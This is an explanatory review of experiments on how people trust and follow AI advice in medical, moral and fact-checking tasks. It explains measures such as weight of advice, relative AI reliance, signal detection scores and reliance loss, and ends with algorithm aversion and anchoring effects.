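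The trust rating combined three questions, about trust in the recommendation, its transparency and how likely the participant was to act on it. Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on this seven-point scale, after adjustment for other differences between the cases. Yet they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones. These figures count 50 decisions that participants failed to make within a time limit as rejections. Without them, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations.

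Participants reported modestly less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones, even before they knew the answer. Their distrust was warranted, and they gradually learned that the system was wrong about half the time. They acted on their doubts, accepting 84% of right recommendations but only 50% of wrong ones, though they still followed a lot of bad advice.

The first wrong recommendation came fifth, after four right ones. Average trust fell to about 3.5 out of 7, just below the middle of the scale, and 28 of the 68 participants accepted the recommendation. We can't tell from the averages whether these 28 were the ones who still trusted it. Choudhury and colleagues say their results don't show that anyone recognised an error and accepted it anyway. They did not preregister the study or check participants' professional credentials, and diagnosing patients is not a typical nursing task,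 so the 50% is a poor guide to what happens in clinics.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues comes closer to showing people overrule their own judgment. Participants followed advice they knew came from AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. The evidence in front of them gave participants reason to distrust that recommendation, but this is different from reporting that they distrusted the AI. Someone who thinks highly of AI could reasonably conclude that their own assessment was mistaken.

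### A less competent author, but advice just as good

People may also separate their opinion of an adviser from their opinion of its advice. Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023), in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, tested this in four experiments with 3,308 people in the US. Participants in the first read a text about a problem for society, such as global warming or fake news. Either ChatGPT or a human expert had written the text, and only some participants learned which. In the second and third experiments, everyone read advice from ChatGPT on a personal goal, such as saving money or quitting smoking, and again only some knew that AI had written it. They rated the author's competence on a seven-point scale:

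| | Author not disclosed | Author disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Problem for society, human expert | 5.32 | 5.47 |
| Problem for society, AI | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| Personal goal they chose, AI | 5.67 | 5.24 |
| Personal goal assigned to them, AI | 5.62 | 5.32 |

People rated the AI author as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but they didn't rate its text significantly worse. Böhm and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether any remaining difference in the content ratings was too small to matter, and in all three experiments it was.

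The tests were inconclusive on whether disclosure changed people's intention to follow the advice, the outcome that matters most here. Böhm and colleagues found no significant effect but couldn't rule out a small one. They also didn't check whether anyone went on to save money or quit smoking. One sentence in their description of the procedure seems to mean that even participants in the disclosed groups rated the text without knowing who wrote it. That would explain why disclosure left the content ratings unchanged. But the sentence is probably a slip, since they treat those ratings as a test of disclosure in the rest of the paper.

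Participants in these experiments reported distrust only in a relative sense. A rating of about 5 out of 7 is fairly good, and those who gave it would have had little reason to ignore the advice. The result shows that people can rate an AI author lower without rating what it wrote lower, but not that they would follow an author they considered incompetent.

The lower opinion of AI seemed to matter when people chose an adviser. In the fourth experiment, participants read one text by a human expert and one by ChatGPT, rated both, and then chose which kind of adviser they wanted for a different problem. Only 23% chose AI if they had not learned who wrote which text, compared with 32% if they had. Participants liked the AI text better on average, and those who learned that AI had written the text they preferred were more likely to choose AI. In the experiments with the teachers and doctors, participants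 received the advice without asking for it, and people who would never have consulted an AI system may still find its answer reasonable once they read it.

### Moral advice and the belief that it made no difference

People can't check an answer to a moral question against a list of correct ones, so information about the adviser might matter more. In *Zombies in the loop?* (2022), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave people an algorithm's advice on an ethical dilemma, along with information that warranted distrust of the algorithm. Participants had this information before they decided, but followed the advice anyway. Following advice is not in itself evidence of trust, although the paper's subtitle refers to humans who "trust" untrustworthy advisers.

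The algorithm in that experiment gave no arguments for its recommendation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, studied an adviser that did. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant then read one of these answers and a version of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the person can save the five by pushing a large stranger in front of the trolley.

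Participants' judgments of the sacrifice tended to follow the advice. In the bridge version, most favoured pushing the stranger after advice to do so and opposed it after advice against it. The effect was similar whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser. The moral adviser may have had somewhat more influence in the bridge version, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

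This experiment is about unreliable advice more than distrust. Each participant saw only one answer, so they couldn't know that ChatGPT had also argued the opposite. Krügel and colleagues report no trust ratings, and participants' only reason for doubt was that the adviser was a chatbot. ChatGPT has also changed since then. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025) presents evidence that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian (more inclined to judge by the number of lives saved) from one version to the next.

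The effect may also be smaller than it appears. The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both their adviser and what it had recommended. They had announced this rule in advance, and it makes sense to exclude people who hadn't taken in the advice. But people who followed the advice may have remembered it better than people who dismissed it, in which case the rule would make the advice look more influential than it was.

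Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Many could have been right, since the advice will often have matched what they already thought. To test the claim, the researchers compared the judgments participants thought they would have made on their own. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, these judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to think they would have approved of it anyway, so some participants must have been wrong about how they would have judged without the advice.

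Participants were a little more realistic about other people. Only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. So when people say a machine's advice didn't affect their decision, that is weak evidence that it didn't.

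## How influence is measured apart from trust

Since people can be wrong about how much a machine influenced them, researchers must infer its influence from their decisions. Counting how often people agree with the machine isn't enough. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) analysed four experiments in which clinicians diagnosed cases with help from AI. In one, radiologists read knee MRI scans, and their final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases. In another, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and their final answers matched the AI's in 72% of cases.

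These figures are almost identical, but the clinicians had also recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The radiologists changed only 6% of their diagnoses afterwards, and about half of those changes were away from the AI's answer, so their agreement with it was around 71% from the start. The orthopaedists changed 24% of theirs, mostly towards the AI's answer, so their agreement rose from about 58%.

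### Estimating the answer without advice

Both experiments used the judge-advisor procedure, which uses people's first answers to estimate, imperfectly, what they would have decided without advice. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, so the procedure could understate how much advice influences someone who sees it straight away. It also makes people think about the problem alone first, which many users of real systems never do.

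Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw an AI's prediction together with the question, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, but equally accurate groups can rely on advice to different degrees. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the best scores the two groups could have achieved were different, and suggested reconsidering the conclusion that the order made little difference.

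A second look can also change an answer without any influence from the advice. In the largest of the four medical experiments, clinicians watched short endoscopy videos, gave a diagnosis, and then watched each video again with the AI's markings on it. A clinician who ignored the markings but spotted a lesion on the second viewing would usually still have moved towards the AI's answer, because the AI was right 80% of the time.

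Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 participants classify the same 216 images twice, first without advice and then, one to nine days later, with it. The delay reduced the problem of commitment, since few people would feel bound by an answer they gave days earlier. But people's answers to difficult images also vary from day to day, which makes the results harder to interpret. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, participants agreed with the advice 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong.

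Much of the gap between these switch rates could arise without any influence from the advice, even though it looks like a good ability to tell right advice from wrong. Participants' average score without advice means they got roughly two-thirds of the images right. If their mistakes in the two sessions were unrelated, someone who never looked at the advice would also appear to switch to right advice about two-thirds of the time and to wrong advice about one-third of the time. Real answers are more consistent than that, and other results from the experiment show that the advice had an effect, but the switch rates alone can't show how large it was.

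Using a control group that never sees the advice avoids the problems of asking people twice, when they may stick to their first answer or change it only because they looked again. Suppose 40% of the control group choose a certain answer, compared with 55% of a group whose adviser recommends it. If the groups are large and people were randomly assigned to them, the advice raised the share by about 15 percentage points. But this is only the net effect. Perhaps 15 people in every 100 moved towards the advice, or perhaps 25 moved towards it and 10 moved away. The comparison also can't identify who moved, which is a serious drawback for a researcher who wants to know whether those people distrusted the machine.

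Researchers can also randomly assign people to receive different advice, as Krügel and colleagues did with the trolley problem. Any systematic difference between the groups' judgments must then come from the advice. But without a group that receives no advice, researchers can't tell whether people were persuaded by the argument for sacrificing one person, the argument against it, or both.

Another limitation of random advice on questions with right answers, such as the robot's verdicts in the drone experiments, is that it can show that people give way to a machine, but not how well they would catch the mistakes of a real system that tends to fail on certain kinds of cases. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no pattern to find.

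The experiments on grading and radiology gave identical advice different labels, which isolates the effect of the supposed source, not the effect of the advice. If the label makes no difference, people may have ignored the advice or followed it completely, whichever label it had.

### The limits of the weight of advice

The weight of advice (WOA), the usual measure of influence on numerical estimates, is undefined when the advice equals the person's first estimate. Dropping those trials also removes from the data any increase in confidence that the agreement produced.

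Advice close to the first estimate causes more problems than advice equal to it, because small changes in the estimate then produce extreme values of weight of advice (WOA). Someone who first guesses 100 sweets, sees a suggestion of 102 and settles on 105 has a WOA of 5/2 = 2.5. If the suggestion had been 140, the same change would have given 5/40 = 0.125. A few values as large as the first can dominate an average.

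Researchers often truncate WOA, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. But truncation can make ignored advice look influential. Suppose someone ignores the advice but thinks again, and their second estimate is equally likely to be 5 higher or 5 lower than the first. If the advice is 20 higher than the first estimate, WOA is 0.25 half the time and −0.25 the other half, and the average is correctly 0. Truncation turns the −0.25 into 0 and raises the average to 0.125. If the advice is only 5 higher, WOA is 1 or −1, and the truncated average is 0.5, the same as if the person had moved halfway to the advice.

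Some versions of the formula have a similar fault because they don't record the direction of movement. Campagner and colleagues, for example, print it with absolute values, so a person who starts at 100, is advised 140 and moves away to 90 gets the same score, 0.25, as one who moves towards the advice to 110.

A researcher could avoid the extreme values by always placing the advice at a fixed distance from the person's first estimate, though a real program's advice wouldn't depend on the user's guess. Even then, researchers couldn't tell from WOA alone why the estimate moved. A person with a WOA of 0.25 may have decided that the program deserved a quarter of the weight, or may have drifted a quarter of the way towards a number they meant to ignore. Similarly, an average WOA of 0.5 could mean that everyone went halfway or that half of the people adopted the advice and half rejected it.

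### Following right advice and wrong advice

Yes-or-no decisions have no halfway point, so weight of advice (WOA) can only be 0 or 1. Researchers instead use the switch rate, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. This rate does not distinguish switches that correct a mistake from switches that cause one.

Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers those in which the person was first right and the advice was wrong:

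RAIR = (switched to the right answer) / (first wrong, advice right)

RSR = (kept the right answer) / (first right, advice wrong)

Suppose that Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 two-option questions. They happen to give the same first answers and receive the same advice, but switch on different numbers of questions:

| First answer | Advice | Questions | Ana switches | Ben switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
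| Right | Right | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Ana corrects 18 of the 30 mistakes that the advice could have fixed, so her RAIR is 18/30 = 0.6. She keeps 6 of the 10 right answers that the advice contradicted, which makes her RSR 6/10 = 0.6. Ben's RAIR is higher, at 24/30 = 0.8, but his RSR is only 2/10 = 0.2.

RAIR and RSR need to be read together. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using reviews chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Among participants who received advice without an explanation, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. These participants therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. They were reluctant to change their answers and hardly distinguished between good and bad advice,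 although the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

Comparing RAIR or RSR between groups also requires care, because people's first answers determine which cases count. If experts make fewer initial mistakes than novices, their RAIR will be based on fewer and probably harder questions.

### Telling good advice from bad, and readiness to accept it

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two tendencies that RAIR and RSR mix together. Applied to advice, it starts with the share of right advice that a person follows (the hit rate, *H*) and the share of wrong advice they follow (the false alarm rate, *F*). On disagreement trials with two options, *H* is RAIR and *F* is 1 − RSR. The theory converts these shares into two scores:

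d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first score, d′, measures sensitivity and is 0 if the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, measures bias and is negative for people who readily accept advice and positive for people who tend to reject it.

Ana follows 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, which gives her a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of 0. Ben follows 80% of both, so his d′ is 0 and his c is about −0.8. He accepts advice more readily than Ana but can't tell right advice from wrong. For the people who judged hotel reviews without explanations, the group averages give a d′ of only about 0.04 and a c of about 0.6.

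Something that makes people follow more correct advice may do so only by making them follow more advice of every kind, including wrong advice. Two measures separate these effects. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct answer despite wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that an overall score can mislead in a similar way. Adding explanations raised its score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not detectably depend on whether the advice was right.

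Sensitivity on disagreement trials depends on more than skill at judging machines. When a question has two options and the machine disagrees with a person's first answer, recognising that the machine is right also means recognising that the first answer was wrong. A person with a high d′ may know a lot about the AI's weaknesses, or may just be good at catching their own mistakes.

Peters and Scharlau applied the same theory differently, using d′ to measure how well participants distinguished the two kinds of image, such as real photographs from fake ones. It averaged 0.95 without advice, 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. Ideally, right advice would raise the score and wrong advice would not change it. Practice might explain part of the rise, since participants had seen the images before, but it can't explain the fall. The fall is therefore good evidence that the advice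 influenced participants.

### The cost of relying badly

RAIR, RSR, d′ and c can't be used to determine how often a person should follow the machine. The common rule is to follow it when it's right and reject it when it's wrong, but nobody can do this reliably without already knowing the answers. Guo and colleagues also point out that the rule can lead to contradictory conclusions. People with AI advice often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But researchers who count the mistakes often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, a sign of relying on it too much.

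Their alternative compares people with an imaginary decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each case and always makes the better bet. The comparison uses four scores:

- the rational baseline, which is what one would get by always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better
- the rational benchmark, *R*, which is the imaginary decision-maker's score when free to choose case by case
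- the constrained benchmark, *R*ᵐ, which is the best score possible if this decision-maker has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person
- the real person's score, *B*

The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources well. The real person's shortfall then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / Δ

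discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss is how much worse decisions get when people follow the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is how much worse they get when people follow it in the wrong cases.

Ana and Ben would each get 60 questions right alone, and the machine gets 80 right, so the baseline is 80. If the details of each question reveal who is right, the imaginary decision-maker gets 90, because both answers are wrong on the other 10. Δ is therefore 90 − 80 = 10. Ana switches to the machine's answer in 22 of the 40 disagreements and gets 74 questions right. She would have got 82 if she had chosen the best 22 disagreements to switch on. Ben switches 32 times and gets 76, but could have got 88 with the same number of switches.

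| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74 | 76 |
| Best possible with as many switches | 82 | 88 |
| Reliance loss | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Ben can't tell good advice from bad, but he scores higher than Ana because he follows the machine more often, and it is right in three-quarters of the cases where they disagree with it. Both would have scored higher if they had followed the machine every time.

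Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the AI's advice than they or the AI did alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

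The result depends on how much a perfectly rational person could have known. If every question is different, the data can't show how often the AI is right on each kind. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the recorded outcomes as predictable, which sets the benchmark too high and counts some bad luck as poor discrimination. They repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, which lowers the benchmark, and say this confirmed their conclusions.

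### Influence in four medical experiments

Campagner and colleagues put more emphasis on whether advice changes decisions at all. Their influence index compares the AI's agreement with people's final answers to its agreement with their first answers, after correcting both for agreement that would arise by chance:

influence index = (adjusted agreement after advice) − (adjusted agreement before advice)

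Ana's first answers match the machine's on 60 questions, and her final answers match on 82. If each option is right half of the time, chance would produce about 50% agreement. Adjusted for chance, her agreement is (60 − 50)/50 = 0.20 for her first answers and (82 − 50)/50 = 0.64 for her final ones. The difference, 0.44, is her index. Ben's index is 0.64 because he switches to the machine's answer more often. Neither index depends on whether the machine was right.

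To measure harm, the researchers compare how often people adopt wrong advice after being right with how often they resist it. They call this ratio automation bias. A second ratio, self-anchoring bias, compares how often people reject right advice after being wrong with how often they accept it. Both are odds ratios, and a value of 1 means that the two responses were equally common. (The paper equates an automation bias of 1 with an RSR of 0, but its formula makes that an RSR of 0.5.)

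| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI after advice | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

The radiologists who read MRI scans almost never changed a right answer when the AI disagreed, but they also rejected most of its corrections. They were 79% accurate and the AI was 80% accurate, so they had no obvious reason to defer to it in general.

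The last row, which shows how far appropriate reliance exceeded the level the researchers would expect by chance, is harder to interpret. It is negative for the X-ray experiment, even though the influence index was highest there and advice halved the odds of an error. The way the researchers count agreement may explain this. If a clinician is right and the AI agrees, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician becomes more confident, so a clinician who was already certain and stays certain counts as a failure. The chance calculation assumes that confidence always goes up or down, so cases in which it stays the same can push the score below zero.

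The project's overall size also makes the evidence for each result look stronger than it is. Campagner and colleagues describe it as covering 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions, although the four experiments had 314 participants in total. Most of the decisions come from the endoscopy experiment. The X-ray result rests on seven orthopaedists who looked at 12 images each. The influence index is still a clear improvement on raw agreement, but it would be more convincing with a comparison group that diagnosed every case twice without advice.

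### Asking people about trust

None of these measures shows what people think of the machine. The simplest way to find out is to ask a single question. Peters and Scharlau asked participants how much they trusted the advice and how much they distrusted it, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the questions were short, they could repeat them five times during the task and track changes. But one question can't separate doubts about competence from other doubts, such as those about honesty. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and one about whether it had the person's best interests in mind. Answers to the four were consistent, which makes their average less sensitive to the wording of any one statement. A longer questionnaire is more disruptive, however, and they used theirs only once, after the task.

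Researchers also disagree about whether distrust is just low trust. Lewicki and colleagues argued in 1998 that the two are separate, so a person can have a lot of both. For example, someone may expect a program to be useful but check everything it produces because they are wary of it. If trust and distrust are separate, a low score on a trust questionnaire could mean either active suspicion or no strong opinion. Peters and Scharlau favour this view, but their results don't settle the matter. Participants who reported more trust reported much less distrust, perhaps because they treated one question as the reverse of the other.

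Asking about trust before the decision prevents people from adjusting their ratings to justify what they decided, but it may put them on their guard or make them feel they should act consistently with their answer. One solution is to ask a random half of participants before the decision and the other half afterwards, then check whether the timing changes how often people follow the advice.

### What would show following despite distrust

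To show that a person followed a machine they distrusted, a researcher needs that person's trust rating of that particular machine, given before the decision. The rating must be low in absolute terms, not just lower than the rating of a human. The researcher also needs the person's answer without advice, advice that contradicts it, and the final decision. All of these must be recorded for the same person, because group averages can't show whether the people who switched were the distrustful ones. A comparison group should answer twice without advice, to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

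Asking people to estimate their own chance of being right and the machine's would also help. Someone who gives a poor program a 55% chance of being right on a two-option question, and their own guess 50%, has a good reason to follow the program. If they follow it while giving it a 30% chance, something else must explain their choice.

None of the experiments described so far recorded all of this. Peters and Scharlau's comes closest. It recorded answers given without advice, plenty of disagreements with the AI, and repeated ratings of both trust and distrust, some of which were made before later decisions. But they analysed the ratings as averages and correlations, and did not report how often the most distrustful participants switched to the AI's answer.

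## How well reported trust predicts what people do

When researchers measure both trust and behavior in the same people, those who trust a machine more usually follow it more. The link tends to be weak or moderate, so people with little trust may still follow the machine often.

### Fact-checking with an AI system

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to check, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could open the two documents behind the verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

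Participants who reported more trust in the system used its predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variance in how often people used the predictions. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 36% of the less trusting half would still be in the half that used the predictions more.

Some of these less trusting people may have used a prediction because they had checked it. Participants with lower trust reported using the documents more (a correlation of −0.29), and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who accepts a prediction after checking it against the documents is relying mainly on the documents.

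Warren and colleagues also report results that contradict the overall correlation of 0.425 between trust and use of the predictions. Participants were in three groups that saw different kinds of explanation, and the reported correlation is negative in every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not detectably differ in average trust or in how often they used the predictions, so three negative correlations couldn't combine into a clearly positive one. Their average is −0.29, the same as the overall correlation between trust and use of the documents, so they may be mislabelled results for the documents. In that case the 0.425 stands, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

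Even if the figure is right, it measures agreement with the AI rather than the AI's influence, because participants did not give their own answers before seeing the AI's. They also rated their trust at the end. Someone who checked eight predictions and found most of them convincing would have used more of them and then reported more trust.

### Dermatologists who trusted the AI more

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The researchers recorded each first rating, then showed the dermatologists an AI's rating and let them move the slider. They told the dermatologists that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the images. After the task, the dermatologists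 answered five questions about their trust in the system.

The advice had little influence on them. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer 10% of the time (their RAIR). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer 86% of the time (their RSR). Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

Trust predicted weight of advice (WOA), RAIR and RSR. According to the paper, it explained 5.8% of the variance in WOA, 24.1% in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but the last two figures appear to be mistakes. When a regression has a single predictor, the share of variance it explains (*R*²) follows from two other numbers that the paper prints, the test statistic *F* and its degrees of freedom:

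*R*² = *F* / (*F* + degrees of freedom)

For RAIR, this gives 13.9 / (13.9 + 222) = 0.059, or 5.9%.

| | Share of variance in the paper | Share implied by *F* | Implied correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOA | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.24 |
| RAIR | 24.1% | 5.9% | 0.24 |
| RSR | 21% | 4.4% | −0.21 |

The paper reports that trust explained up to 24.1% of the variance in reliance, but that figure and the 21% figure look like unsquared correlations. If so, the 24.1% is about four times too high, and trust predicted all three measures about equally weakly.

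For each extra point of trust on the five-point scale, RAIR was about 5 percentage points higher and RSR about 7 points lower. So dermatologists who trusted the AI more accepted more of its right advice, but they also gave up more of their own right answers when it was wrong. In signal detection terms, they were readier to accept advice of any kind (bias) but no better at telling good advice from bad (sensitivity).

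Whether more trust helps therefore depends on how often the machine is right when the person is wrong. On average, each dermatologist had about six chances to correct a mistake and two or three chances to be misled. An extra point of trust would have been associated with about 0.3 more corrected answers and 0.2 more spoiled ones, a net gain of about 0.1 correct answers across 24 images. With a less accurate AI, the same extra trust would have done harm. Too little trust can also do harm, by leading doctors to reject correct diagnoses.

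The way Küper and colleagues scored answers makes RSR hard to interpret. They counted anything from 41 to 60 on the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion was scored as going from right to wrong, though she may only have become less sure. Experience could also explain part of the correlations. Dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the AI less and followed it less, even though they were not detectably more accurate than their less experienced colleagues.

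### People who abandon an algorithm after it errs

Research on algorithm aversion provides the best evidence that people stop using a machine when they lose confidence in it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and used MBA students' applications to predict how well the students had done. They could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that came close to the truth, but had to decide beforehand whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for all ten.

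Before choosing whether to bet on the model, some participants saw how it did on 15 other students, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and some did neither. Participants' errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and nearly twice as large in a task about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Even people who had just seen the model beat the human tended to avoid it, and this was clear in three of the four experiments.

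In the first experiment, people who had seen the model's results were also less confident in it, rating their confidence at 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.1 for those who had not. Confidence in the human forecasts changed little after people saw the human's errors, although those errors were larger than the model's. A mediation analysis suggested that people abandoned the model partly because they had lost confidence in it.

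Confidence in the model did not fully determine whether people chose it. People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, yet most of them bet on the human. In general, most people chose the model only if they had more confidence in it than in the human. In one experiment, participants who were given an easier target for the bonus had more confidence in their own forecasts than the others did (3.2 compared with 2.7) but about the same confidence in the model, and fewer of them chose it.

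Self-confidence seems to matter for other kinds of automation too. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, had people manage a simulated warehouse with optional automation, and those with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. A person can therefore distrust a machine and still use it because they trust their own ability even less. This fits the students who resisted GPT-4.5 on questions they felt sure about but gave in on one they felt unsure about.

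The design of the betting experiments may also help explain why people abandoned the model, while participants in other experiments kept following a machine that had failed. Participants had to commit before they saw the forecasts, and betting on the model meant giving up all control. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020) reviewed the research and concluded that people are more averse to algorithms that act on their own than to those that only advise.

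### Students who use AI without trusting it

The graduate students doubted AI but used it because it was always available, private and free of judgment, which seems to be the opposite of algorithm aversion. Pal and colleagues had them compare explanations of electrical engineering problems written by people and by AI. Some explanations were wrong, and in one round the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote them.

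Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may be independent in education. But with only eight people, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong link would be easy to miss. The students reported their own use of AI, and the researchers did not measure whether its advice changed their answers.

By contrast, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), a larger survey, tested a new trust questionnaire and found that people with higher trust scores tended to say they used generative AI more often (a correlation of 0.44) and that it was more important to them (0.59). These are self-reports too, and someone enthusiastic about AI may give high answers to every question. Still, the correlations make it unlikely that trust and use are unrelated in general. The students' accounts are more useful for explaining the exceptions,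 since people may use a tool they doubt when every alternative is unavailable or embarrassing.

### What a moderate correlation leaves open

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation across people between reported trust and use was "quite low" on average. It also found that, in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. If the same is true when reliability falls, people's trust in a machine will drop faster than their compliance with it.

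A low correlation can also be a product of poor measurement. Random error in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust score × reliability of behaviour score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between people. The dermatologists' trust questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.9. Their RSR scores were probably much less reliable, because each was based on fewer than three cases on average, so one changed answer could move a score by a third or more. If the reliability of RSR was 0.3, a true correlation of 0.5 in size would appear as 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.3) = 0.26, not far from the 0.21 in the data. But the paper doesn't report the reliability of RSR, so we can't work out the true correlation.

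Correlations also shrink when the people in an experiment are too alike, a problem known as restricted range. The dermatologists shared a profession, used the same AI and heard the same claim about its accuracy, so their trust probably varied less than it would across different people and systems. If the spread of trust is halved and its effect on behaviour stays the same, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28. If everyone behaves the same way, no correlation can be calculated. This happened in the main smoke experiment, where all 26 people followed the robot, though trust may still have affected their behaviour.

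Asking about trust only after the decision, as in the simulated evacuation, can have the opposite effect and make the correlation too high.

A moderate correlation between trust and following, even if measured perfectly, would allow people with low trust to follow a machine often, because a correlation describes differences between people and not how much they follow overall. Suppose people follow a machine in 60% of disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the correlation with trust is 0.425. Someone whose trust is one standard deviation below average, lower than about 84% of people, would be expected to follow it in 60 − 0.425 × 20 = 51.5% of disagreements. If the average were 80%, with the same correlation and standard deviation, that person would be expected to follow it in 71.5% of disagreements.

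Below-average trust isn't necessarily distrust. If most people rate a machine highly, someone well below the average may still think it's fairly good. Researchers could check this by reporting how often people followed the machine at each level of trust, including the lowest, instead of only a correlation.

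## Anchoring: the pull of an answer already seen

People with little trust in a machine may still follow it fairly often, and one possible reason is that seeing its answer changes their own. In anchoring, a number or answer that someone has already seen pulls their later judgment toward it, even when it carries no information. This could affect even people who think a machine is useless and don't intend to use its advice.

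*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

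The two numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates were 20 points apart, so the estimates moved 20/55 = 0.36 of a point for each point on the wheel. That resembles a weight of advice (WOA) of 0.36. But people in a judge-advisor experiment have already given their own estimate, which may act as a competing anchor.

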